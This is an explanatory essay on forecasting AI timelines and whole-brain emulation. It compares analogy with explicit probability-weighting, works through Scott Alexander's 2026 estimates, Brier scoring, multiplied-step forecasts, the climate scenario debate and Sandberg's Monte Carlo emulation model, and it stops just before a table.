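# Forecasting AI and whole-brain emulation with explicit probabilities and with analogies to past technologies

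## Two ways to forecast a new technology

People who forecast artificial intelligence try to estimate when machines will be able to do a given kind of work, how soon others will use them for it, and how sure anyone can be of either estimate. They commonly use two methods. In forecasting by analogy, they choose an earlier technology, such as the personal computer or electric power, and expect the new one to follow its course. In explicit weighting, they list the possible futures and give each a probability, so that the probabilities sum to 100%.

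Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the mental work people are paid for. Nearly all current work towards AGI involves training computer programs on large amounts of data. Whole-brain emulation would instead use a scan of a particular brain to build a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Writers on the subject long discussed emulation as a rival route to human-level machine intelligence, so a forecaster who leaves it out of the possible routes has given it a probability of zero, perhaps without meaning to. Emulation is also hard to forecast by analogy, since no earlier technology copied the people who did the work.

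### One question, answered twice

Will AI do half of office work by the end of 2035?

In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. If AI followed the same path starting in 2026, most jobs would use it by 2046 rather than by 2035. The analogy also suggests why adoption could take this long. Companies that wanted computers also needed IT departments, security experts and specialist software, and companies that want AI may have similar needs.

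In the same essay, Alexander defines AGI as an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it exists by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates the diffusion gap, the time between that AI existing and AI actually doing half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10.

| Future | Probability | Chance that AI then does half of office work by the end of 2035 | Contribution |
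|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2027 | 25% | 45% | 11% |
| AGI between 2028 and 2034 | 25% | 30% | 8% |
| AGI in 2035 or later, or never | 50% | about 0% | 0% |
| All futures | 100% | | 19% |

The 45% and 30% come from linear interpolation between Alexander's two figures for the gap. If AGI arrives in 2027, eight years remain, which is most of the way from 3 to 10. If it arrives between 2028 and 2034, one to eight years remain. The calculation assumes that the gap is no shorter for a late AGI than for an early one, which is doubtful. It also assumes that no AI short of AGI could do half of office work, which is even more doubtful, because a system able to do 60% of the jobs could in principle do half of them. The 19% is therefore rough and probably somewhat low.

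Both methods make "no" the more likely answer. The analogy also gives a date and an explanation that can be checked, for example by looking at how long firms take to install new systems. But it doesn't include an estimate of how often a new technology spreads at the same pace as an old one. The table does show this uncertainty, and a college that trains bookkeepers might well plan differently for a one-in-five chance than for a flat no. The table doesn't explain why offices would be slow, so Alexander takes an explanation from the analogy. He starts with the computer's 20 years and shortens it to a median of ten because AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way.

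A scenario describes a course of events, with or without a probability. The most likely scenario in Astral Codex Ten has AGI arriving around 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. Alexander's own figures put a 25% probability on AGI arriving in the eighteen months before 2028 and another 25% on the seven years from 2028 to 2034, which is less than four percentage points a year. The scenario and the probabilities do not quite fit. The scenario is easy to read and to mistake for the forecast, and readers can notice the mismatch only if they also have the probabilities.

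A forecaster can also use a group of analogies, called a reference class, and take the outcomes of those past cases as a base rate for the new one. If 14 of 20 earlier office technologies had taken more than fifteen years to spread, a forecaster might start with a 70% probability that AI will too. A single case, such as the personal computer, gives no frequency to start from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) includes reasoning from economists who pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, each with a lag of several decades between wide use and higher productivity. Three cases are still too few for a reliable base rate, and these were ones that came readily to mind.

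### What a probability means and how to score it

The 19% is a degree of belief, not a frequency, because nobody can run the next nine years a hundred times and count the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the classic way to measure a degree of belief, which is by betting. Your degree of belief in an event is the price you consider fair, whether buying or selling, for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives a 19% chance that AI will do half of office work by the end of 2035 should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 19 cents, a ticket worth a dollar if it does. Bets also show why the probabilities must sum to 100%. If a forecaster sells a "yes" ticket at 19 cents and a "no" ticket at 70, anyone can buy both for 89 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens.

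The 45% and 30% in the table are conditional probabilities: the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. The definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

and multiplying both sides by P(B) gives the sum in the table's last column.

Readers easily overlook the condition in a conditional forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading. Without the condition, the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they treat the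 panel's medians as one person's beliefs. The panel's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is a harder standard than Alexander's, and the difference in definition explains some of the gap between 2034 and 2057.

One test of such probabilities is calibration, which means that events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained half the time when the forecast was 80% or more, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones but set the high probabilities much too high. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone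 who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score takes account of both faults. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. For the 19% forecast:

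- if AI falls short of half of office work in 2035, the score is (0.19 − 0)² = 0.036;
- if AI reaches half, the score is (0.19 − 1)² = 0.656.

A forecaster who says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. A flat "no", read as 0%, scores a perfect 0 if the event doesn't happen and the worst possible 1 if it does. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst.

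The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. If you believe p and state q, the score you should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the probability you state, and it is zero when q equals p. A person who believes 19% but says 0% to sound decisive should expect a score of 0.190, compared with 0.154 for saying 19%. Knowledge also improves the score. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster varied the probability from one occasion to the next and scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, whereas saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

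It takes many resolved questions to separate good judgement from luck. If AI falls short in 2035, the flat "no" will score better than the 19%, and that is the more likely result even if 19% was exactly the right probability to assign. Nobody can score the analogy's "2046" at all until its author says how much probability lies on either side of that date.

### Capability and deployment

The table separates the year in which AI becomes able to do office work from the years that pass before it does that work. Forecasters often confuse the two. The first concerns capability, or what a technology can do, and the second concerns deployment, or how widely people use it in practice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) emphasise this distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Their review, which the research organisation RAND published in April, covers expert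 surveys, prediction platforms, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. It synthesises published work but is not a systematic review. Language models drafted most of the prose, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

The review separates three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built the system, then people build it into widely used products and routines, and later it begins to show in productivity, employment or national security. AI researchers usually forecast when a capability will exist and economists usually forecast its economic effects, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Even a forecast of employment in 2035 may not show how much office work AI will do. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports an expected 17.2%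 fall in employment by 2035 in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI could do half the work in those occupations while employment fell by no more than that, if cheaper work led people to buy more of it.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions and different targets account for much of the apparent disagreement about dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The review attributes the later date to deployment in one place, and elsewhere lists the same difference among the effects of question wording. Both probably contribute, so the 69-year gap is probably not just the time the researchers expected deployment to take. The survey medians alone cannot show how much of the gap each explains.

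Clarifying the definitions does not end the argument either. According to the review, people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about whether larger versions of current systems will suffice for AGI, how fast the economy would absorb it, and how fast AI would improve afterwards.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to measure the sources of the disagreement. They described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities, not adoption, by 2030 and asked respondents for the probability of each. Economists gave, on average, 39% to slow, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid progress. Respondents also forecast the economy, both overall and assuming each scenario. Economists' median forecast for annual US growth in 2050 was 2.5% overall and 3.5% given rapid progress.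 The researchers found that the experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different beliefs about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. However, the scenarios stop at 2030, so two economists who agree about AI progress until then but disagree about the following twenty years would appear to disagree about economics.

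In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite this lag but warn against assuming a similar gap between capability and deployment for AI, because software reaches users almost at once and a capable enough AI might help to install itself. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. Astral Codex Ten, however, names regulation as the main reason the gap could exceed ten years.

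A more basic objection is that there may be little gap to explain. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) calls the talk of diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities". It argues that every job involves a hundred small things a day that need judgement, awareness of the situation and skills learned on the spot, and that no fixed set of trained skills covers them. On this view, firms have held back because the systems cannot yet do the job. If that is right, the weighted forecast should put AGI later than test results suggest and shorten the wait for adoption after it arrives.

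Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common work tasks. Of those who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that task, compared with 25% of those who maintain records. Far fewer had handed over all or nearly all of a task, with 10% doing so for software design and under 7% for each of the other nine. Either cautious employers or AI that cannot finish the job would produce this pattern, so surveys of current use do not settle the matter. The figures do show a weakness in the computer analogy. Its 20-year figure measures the spread of use, and more than half of the people who design software already use AI for it. But the 2035 question concerns something much closer to handing over whole tasks, which only 10% of them have done.

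## Listing the futures and giving them probabilities

The 19% estimate for office work in 2035 depended on several decisions made in passing, such as what counts as half of office work and which futures to include in the table. A forecaster who makes these decisions one at a time is less likely to estimate the probability of the wrong event.

### The procedure

The forecaster first needs an outcome that somebody could check. "Half of office work" might mean half the tasks, half the hours or half the wages, and each would have a different probability. A definition can also make an outcome easy to check but no longer important. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machine intelligence will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave a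 combined probability of 96%, but the question measured intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

The next step is to list the futures, which must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. "AI takes over office work", "regulators hold AI back" and "the economy slumps" make a poor list because all three could happen. Dividing the futures by a single quantity, such as the year AGI arrives, is safer, and each future can then be split again if a second quantity matters.

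Even a careful list will miss something, so the forecaster reserves some probability for "none of these". Alexander's 25% for AGI after 2045 is such a reserve. In Astral Codex Ten he explains it partly as the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and partly as an allowance for the possibility that the able people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology are right. Nobody can calculate how large the reserve should be because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a model can't be used to estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong.

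The probabilities can come from past frequencies, from a model or an average of several, or from judgement. If a forecaster gives every future the same probability, the results depend on how they divided up the list. Suppose the futures are "AGI by 2034", "AGI later" and "never", with a third each. If the forecaster splits the first into "by 2030" and "2031 to 2034" and gives each of the four futures 25%, the probability of AGI by 2034 rises from 33% to 50% without any new evidence about AI.

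If a future is too complicated to judge as a whole, the forecaster can break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. This part of the procedure goes wrong most often.

The last step is to test the probabilities against bets. Someone who gives a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 should be willing to take either side of a bet at odds of three to one against it. If they would take only one side, 25% doesn't match what they believe. Bets also expose loose wording. A bet that office jobs will collapse by the end of 2027 is not a fair test of that 25%, because the outcome also depends on employers adopting the AI. Bets are a weaker test for AGI because the winner might collect in a world where money matters much less.

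### Working through Alexander's numbers

The figures Alexander posted on Astral Codex Ten on 11 June 2026 are precise enough for a reader to check them against each other. They include a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. They also include a 25% chance that the diffusion gap will be under 3 years and a 50% chance that it will be under 10. He gives no 75% figure for the gap because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then.

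How likely is it, on these figures, that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2030? One way to get there is for AGI to exist by the end of 2027 and then spread in under 3 years. If the date and the gap are independent, the probability is

0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625,

or about 6%. This is only a lower bound, because there are other ways to meet the deadline. AGI could arrive in early 2027 and take three and a half years to spread, or arrive in 2029 and take one. Linear interpolation between Alexander's figures, as in the 2035 table, puts these other routes at about two percentage points, for a total of roughly 8%.

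The answer could change much more if the length of the gap depends on when AGI arrives. The second number should be the chance of a short gap given an early AGI. Alexander's reasons suggest that this is above 25%. His main argument for an early AGI is that AI might speed up AI research, and his main argument for a short gap is that AI might organise its own adoption. The same very capable systems could do both. If a short gap had a 60% chance after an early AGI, the product would be 15%. But offices and regulators would have had little time to prepare for an early AGI. If the chance of a short gap were then only 10%, the product would be 2.5%, and 6% would no longer be a lower bound. Given only the two 25% figures, the probability of this route could be anywhere from 0 to 25%.

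Alexander explicitly accounts for dependence elsewhere in the essay. He puts the chance of doom from AI at 20%, and the chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before it is too late to stop a hostile AI at 40%. He does not multiply the 20% by the 60% chance of no pause to get 12%, because a pause is more likely in worlds that were going to turn out well anyway, and because much of its effect would be to postpone the danger.

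A footnote in Astral Codex Ten restricts all the timelines to futures with no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause on AI research. The 50% for AGI by 2034 is therefore a conditional probability, and the unconditional one must be lower if a pause or a war would delay AGI. If there were a 20% chance of an interruption that kept AGI from arriving by 2034, the 50% would fall to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Alexander's 40% probability of a pause can't replace the 20% in this calculation, because some of those pauses would come after AGI.

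Alexander's single most likely story, with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s, has earlier dates than his medians. The main reason is probably the 25% chance he gives to AGI after 2045. That 25% makes the median later, but it mostly reflects doubt about his whole way of thinking, which doesn't suggest a story. Without it, 75% remains, and the interpolated chance of AGI reaches half of that, 37.5%, in the middle of 2031. He doesn't say that he chose the date this way, but it does match the median for the futures in which he is broadly right.

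The most likely scenario can still be unlikely. If we treat the date and the gap as independent, Alexander's figures give a little over a one-in-four chance that AI does half of knowledge work by the end of 2039.

### How multiplication misleads

Even two quantities can cause problems, and some forecasts multiply many more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for a contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and large-scale use, which makes it a much harder standard to meet than Alexander's.

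| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.7% |
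| Caution prompted by AI itself does not | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.4% |

No step looks absurdly pessimistic, and seven of the ten are at 60% or more. The product is tiny because there are ten steps. Even at 80% each, they would leave only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", and say that readers who substitute their own numbers will find it hard to get above 10%. This is because the last seven steps in the table multiply to about 10%, even if the first three are certain.

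The result is also very sensitive to small changes made at every step. Halving the doubt at each one, so that 60% becomes 80%, 40% becomes 70% and so on, raises the final figure thirtyfold, from 0.4% to 12%. That is within the range of estimates from the judges the essay was written to correct.

Critics of this sort of calculation object that it leaves out some routes to the outcome. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the outcome needs every step, and some of these steps seem able to make up for one another. Very good software would need fewer chips, and very good AI could get useful work out of mediocre robots. AI that was slow to learn physical tasks might still be able to do research, including research into faster learning. Suppose success depends on the sum of five independent influences, each as likely to help as to hinder and by similar amounts. The sum has a 50% chance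 of being favourable, but a forecaster who treated the influences as five necessary steps would report the 3% chance that all of them are favourable.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and reply that they kept the steps general. They assumed no particular algorithms and committed firmly only to AI running on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. They also handled an important trade-off within a single step, the one they gave 16%, by combining a very wide range for the computation AGI might need, up to ten thousand times more or less than the brain's, with a forecast that hardware would become at most about a hundred times more efficient in 15 years. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't cover the possibility that AI systems doing AI research would speed up the later steps. People with much higher estimates rely mostly on that possibility.

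Dependence between the steps raises a different problem. In a made-up case, a forecaster considers ten equally difficult steps but can't tell whether the world is an easy one, where each step has a 90% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 10% chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, each step taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives a 0.1% chance that all ten succeed. The correct answer is about 17%, because all ten succeed 35% of the time in the easy world and almost never in the hard one. A forecaster who multiplies the 50% chances overlooks that each success is evidence of being in the easy world. Once the first step has succeeded, the second has an 82% chance, and once both have succeeded, the third has an 89% chance.

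Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they avoided this mistake too, and that their conditional figures sometimes differ a good deal from those they would otherwise have given. They expect companies in a world on course for AGI to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also expect more regulation and a greater risk of war, since a country that saw a rival gain AGI might attack. In their account, then, the condition raises some probabilities and lowers others. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a reader who sees only "46%" for chips and power cannot tell how far the condition moved it. Giving the unconditional figure beside each conditional one would let readers see and dispute the adjustment.

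The last steps also depend on timing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume about a 10% chance of a severe depression in twenty years, and a 50% chance that such a depression delays AGI beyond 2043. The 50% makes sense if AGI would otherwise have arrived near the deadline. If it would have arrived in 2033, hardly any depression would delay it by ten years. So anyone who is more hopeful about the algorithms should also think war, pandemics and depressions less likely to delay AGI past 2043. Changing one row at a time will understate how much that optimism changes the result.

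The probability assigned to each step may also be wrong. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in another contest on the same themes, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but warns that "means are misleading" when the conditional probabilities could be wrong by orders of magnitude. For example, if two steps each have a true probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and the two vary independently, their product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The mean is 25% and the median is 9%. The mean is the right number for a single bet, but the full list of products tells a reader more about what kind of world this probably is.

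### The dispute over unweighted scenarios

All these corrections assume that forecasters should give probabilities, but many people who plan for the distant future disagree. In scenario planning, they describe several futures in detail, usually without assigning them probabilities, and look for a plan that would turn out acceptably in all of them.

The best-known dispute over this practice concerned climate change. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. The IPCC held that nobody could say how likely any of them was. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, Schneider (2001) objected that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, in the same journal, Grubler and Nakicenovic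 (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which was most likely. Nakicenovic had been the lead author of the scenarios.

In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) developed the case for listing futures without probabilities. In the usual method, which they call "predict-then-act", experts agree on probabilities and analysts then rank policies by expected results. They think this works well for a bounded problem but fails under "deep uncertainty", where people do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities to put into it, or the values for judging the results. Experts' probabilities may then be inaccurate, and decision-makers will tend to believe whichever experts suit their existing priorities.

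Their alternative starts with the policies. An analyst might run a model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. Under predict-then-act, the analyst weights the inputs and reports a probability for each result. The alternative instead has the analyst separate the runs where a policy did well from those where it did badly, look for what the bad runs have in common, and ask whether some cheap precaution would help. The analyst brings in probabilities at the end, to work out how likely a person would have to consider the bad cases to justify giving up the policy.

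A college could apply this method to AI when deciding whether to replace its bookkeeping course. If replacing the course now costs $1 million, and keeping it would lose the college $10 million if AI does half of office work by 2035, then replacing it pays if the chance of that is above 10%. Staff who put the chance at 19% and staff who put it at 40% can agree to replace the course without settling their difference, because they only need to decide whether the chance is above or below 10%, which is easier than forecasting it exactly. But a colleague who puts it at 5% still disagrees with both, and they can only resolve that by arguing about probabilities.

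Human choice is a separate reason for caution. *Agreeing to disagree* (Swart, Bernstein and colleagues, 2009) explains the split within the IPCC partly by subject. Natural scientists mostly study systems in which the past determines what follows, whereas social scientists study people, who act on their goals and may choose differently. People can also react to the forecast itself. *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2004) treats such reactions as largely unpredictable and suggests combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. Alexander does this by giving probabilities for dates in a scenario without a pause and leaving the chance of a pause as a separate estimate.

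The usual reply to scenario planners is that if experts don't assign probabilities, readers will. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) reports that users of unweighted scenarios sometimes pick out a few or treat them all as equally likely. Both practices assign probabilities without input from anyone who knows about emissions. Equal weights also give more total probability to whichever kind of future has the most scenarios written about it.

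This argument returned to *Nature* in 2020. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote that researchers were treating RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as the normal course of events when it was a highly unlikely worst case, and they asked for probabilities on all the scenarios. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020) replied in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* that a single set of best estimates can give decision-makers a false sense of certainty. A flood defence may have to last more than fifty years, so its builders need to consider unlikely rises in sea level and plan the points at which they would change course. Yet Lawrence and colleagues agree that RCP8.5 is not among the most likely scenarios, which is a useful judgement of probability even without a number. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether experts should have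 to agree on one set of figures, and less about whether some futures are more likely than others.

Some critics think that deep uncertainty has become an excuse for not assigning probabilities. People often trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, maintains that Knight meant only subjective probability and expected scientists to measure it, while later writers have used the phrase to prevent measurement. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), in *Climate scenarios probabilities maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, derive probabilities for climate scenarios in two ways. One uses maximum entropy, which chooses the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known. The other starts with economists' estimates of the damage done by each tonne of carbon, infers the policies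 those estimates would justify, and then corrects for governments' tendency to do less than economists recommend.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to AI risk probabilities

AI forecasts have a shorter history than climate scenarios and are less grounded in physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

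One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. Forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but none of these is informative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to reason from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. The remaining way is to use personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%.

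A good forecasting record may not be a reason to trust one person's judgement of small risks over another's, because someone who always said 1% for risks that were really one in a million could still keep an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. A second knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. If they answer different questions, it would take on the order of a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably which of them is better.

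The figure of a trillion questions overstates the difficulty, because most of them are needed only to average out the luck of forecasters facing different questions. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event rarer than 1%. An insurer could collect that many, but nobody can collect 800 resolved questions about threats to human survival. The objection therefore holds for extinction but not for rare events in general.

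Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend this objection to all forecasts about AI. They think people can usefully predict AI test results and economic effects if the outcome is clearly defined. The chance that AI does half of office work is a forecast of this kind, and its weak point is the definition of "half of office work". For extinction, they recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, much as the scenario planners do.

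In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and that good policies fit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what the range is. She also sees value in following a number as it changes. The Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February. One case picked out afterwards is weak evidence of accuracy, but it does show how forecasters can use a number to record growing concern in a way they can't with a phrase like "a distinct possibility".

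Numbers also let readers catch mistakes that words such as "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" would hide. In one of Hickman's own examples, a person puts the risk from AI at one in a million, thinks there is a 1% chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total.

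People can still misunderstand each other when they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing a 15% chance of doom from AI as a techno-optimist's view. But words have caused worse confusion. A footnote by Friedman and colleagues recalls a general who was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures in a military plan, because others had misread the Joint Chiefs of Staff's word "fair".

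The best evidence on whether precise probabilities contain real information comes from world politics. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament and replaced the exact percentages with coarser values, as if the forecasters had used common verbal expressions. Accuracy consistently fell, even with the expressions that intelligence analysts are currently advised to use. Friedman and colleagues conclude that explicit probabilities are justified even in a field as complicated as world politics, which counts against the claim that such numbers only make vague feelings look precise. The test required events whose outcomes were known, so it can't show that a forecaster's 3% for extinction by 2100 is better than "unlikely".

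Assigning probabilities to futures also leaves open how precise the figures should be. Alexander says his chance of doom is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below once he allows for one, and that he rounds both to 20% because people object to numbers like 18%. A forecaster who believes 18% but says 20% should expect a Brier score 0.0004 (0.02²) worse than if they had said 18%. If "unlikely" covers everything from 5% to 35% and readers take it to mean 20%, a forecaster who believes 5% and says "unlikely" should expect a score 0.0225 worse, more than fifty times the loss from rounding.

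## Estimating when whole-brain emulation might arrive

Alexander's dates for AGI came directly from his own judgement. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) listed the requirements for whole-brain emulation, guessed how long each might take, and had a computer combine the guesses 100,000 times. Readers can inspect every input and, twelve years later, test several of them.

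### What emulation needs

An emulation needs a scan of a brain, rules for turning the scan into a working model, and enough computing power to run the model.

The scan destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

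A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how the connections change with experience. Researchers have to work out rules for both, partly by recording the activity of living brains. Sandberg calls this requirement "neuroscience". A computer must then apply the rules to all 86 billion neurons in a human brain, fast enough to be useful.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains why imitating a person's behaviour is not enough to emulate them. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in their style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would reproduce the causes of the person's behaviour as well as the behaviour, so it would either have the memory or report that it was absent.

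### Sandberg's simulation

Each of the 100,000 runs has its own randomly chosen inputs. The program first picks the level of detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. Sandberg centred this choice on a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour, which experts at an earlier workshop had favoured, and let it vary by about one step on a scale that runs down to individual molecules. More detail requires more computation. The program then picks a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million–1 billion.

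The program needs a forecast of computer prices to find the year when that budget would buy enough computation. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves, in which progress eventually levels off, to random samples of past data. In the resulting forecasts of how much computation a dollar will buy in 2100, the top of the 90% range is more than 10³⁷ times the bottom.

Sandberg assumed that serious research on scanning would start at a random time in the thirty years after 2014. Scanning would then take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. Neuroscience research would start at the same time, but he gave its duration a standard deviation of thirty years because he found it the hardest part to estimate. He doubted that any past project could help with the estimate, since "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful".

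The last requirement to arrive sets the date:

arrival of emulation = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

Suppose that in one run scanning succeeds in 2037, a big enough computer becomes affordable in 2051, and the neuroscience is ready in 2059. Emulation then arrives in 2059, because neuroscience is the last requirement to be met. Needing all three gives later dates than the separate requirements might suggest. If three independent requirements each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three were ready by then would be only 12.5%. Sandberg's requirements are partly dependent, since a late start to research delays both scanning and neuroscience.

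Emulation arrives before 2040 in 2.4% of the runs in which it arrives at all, by 2053 in 25%, by 2064 in 50% and by 2080 in 75%. Hardware arrives last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg points out that the bottleneck also affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated small animals and be waiting for computers large enough for a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades of little apparent progress. By then, computers might be cheap enough to run huge numbers of emulations at once.

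Progress on one requirement might make another easier, as with the ten steps whose probabilities Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied. Sandberg acknowledges that better scans would probably speed up neuroscience, and vice versa, and that his program leaves this out. Including it would make the estimated dates earlier.

### The runs that never succeed

The quartiles of 2053, 2064 and 2080 cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. In the other 20%, emulation never arrives because computing power levels off too low. Across all runs, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2072.

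Sandberg also tried older hardware data, from 2001, and exponential curves that never level off. The last column below includes the failures, with values interpolated where necessary.

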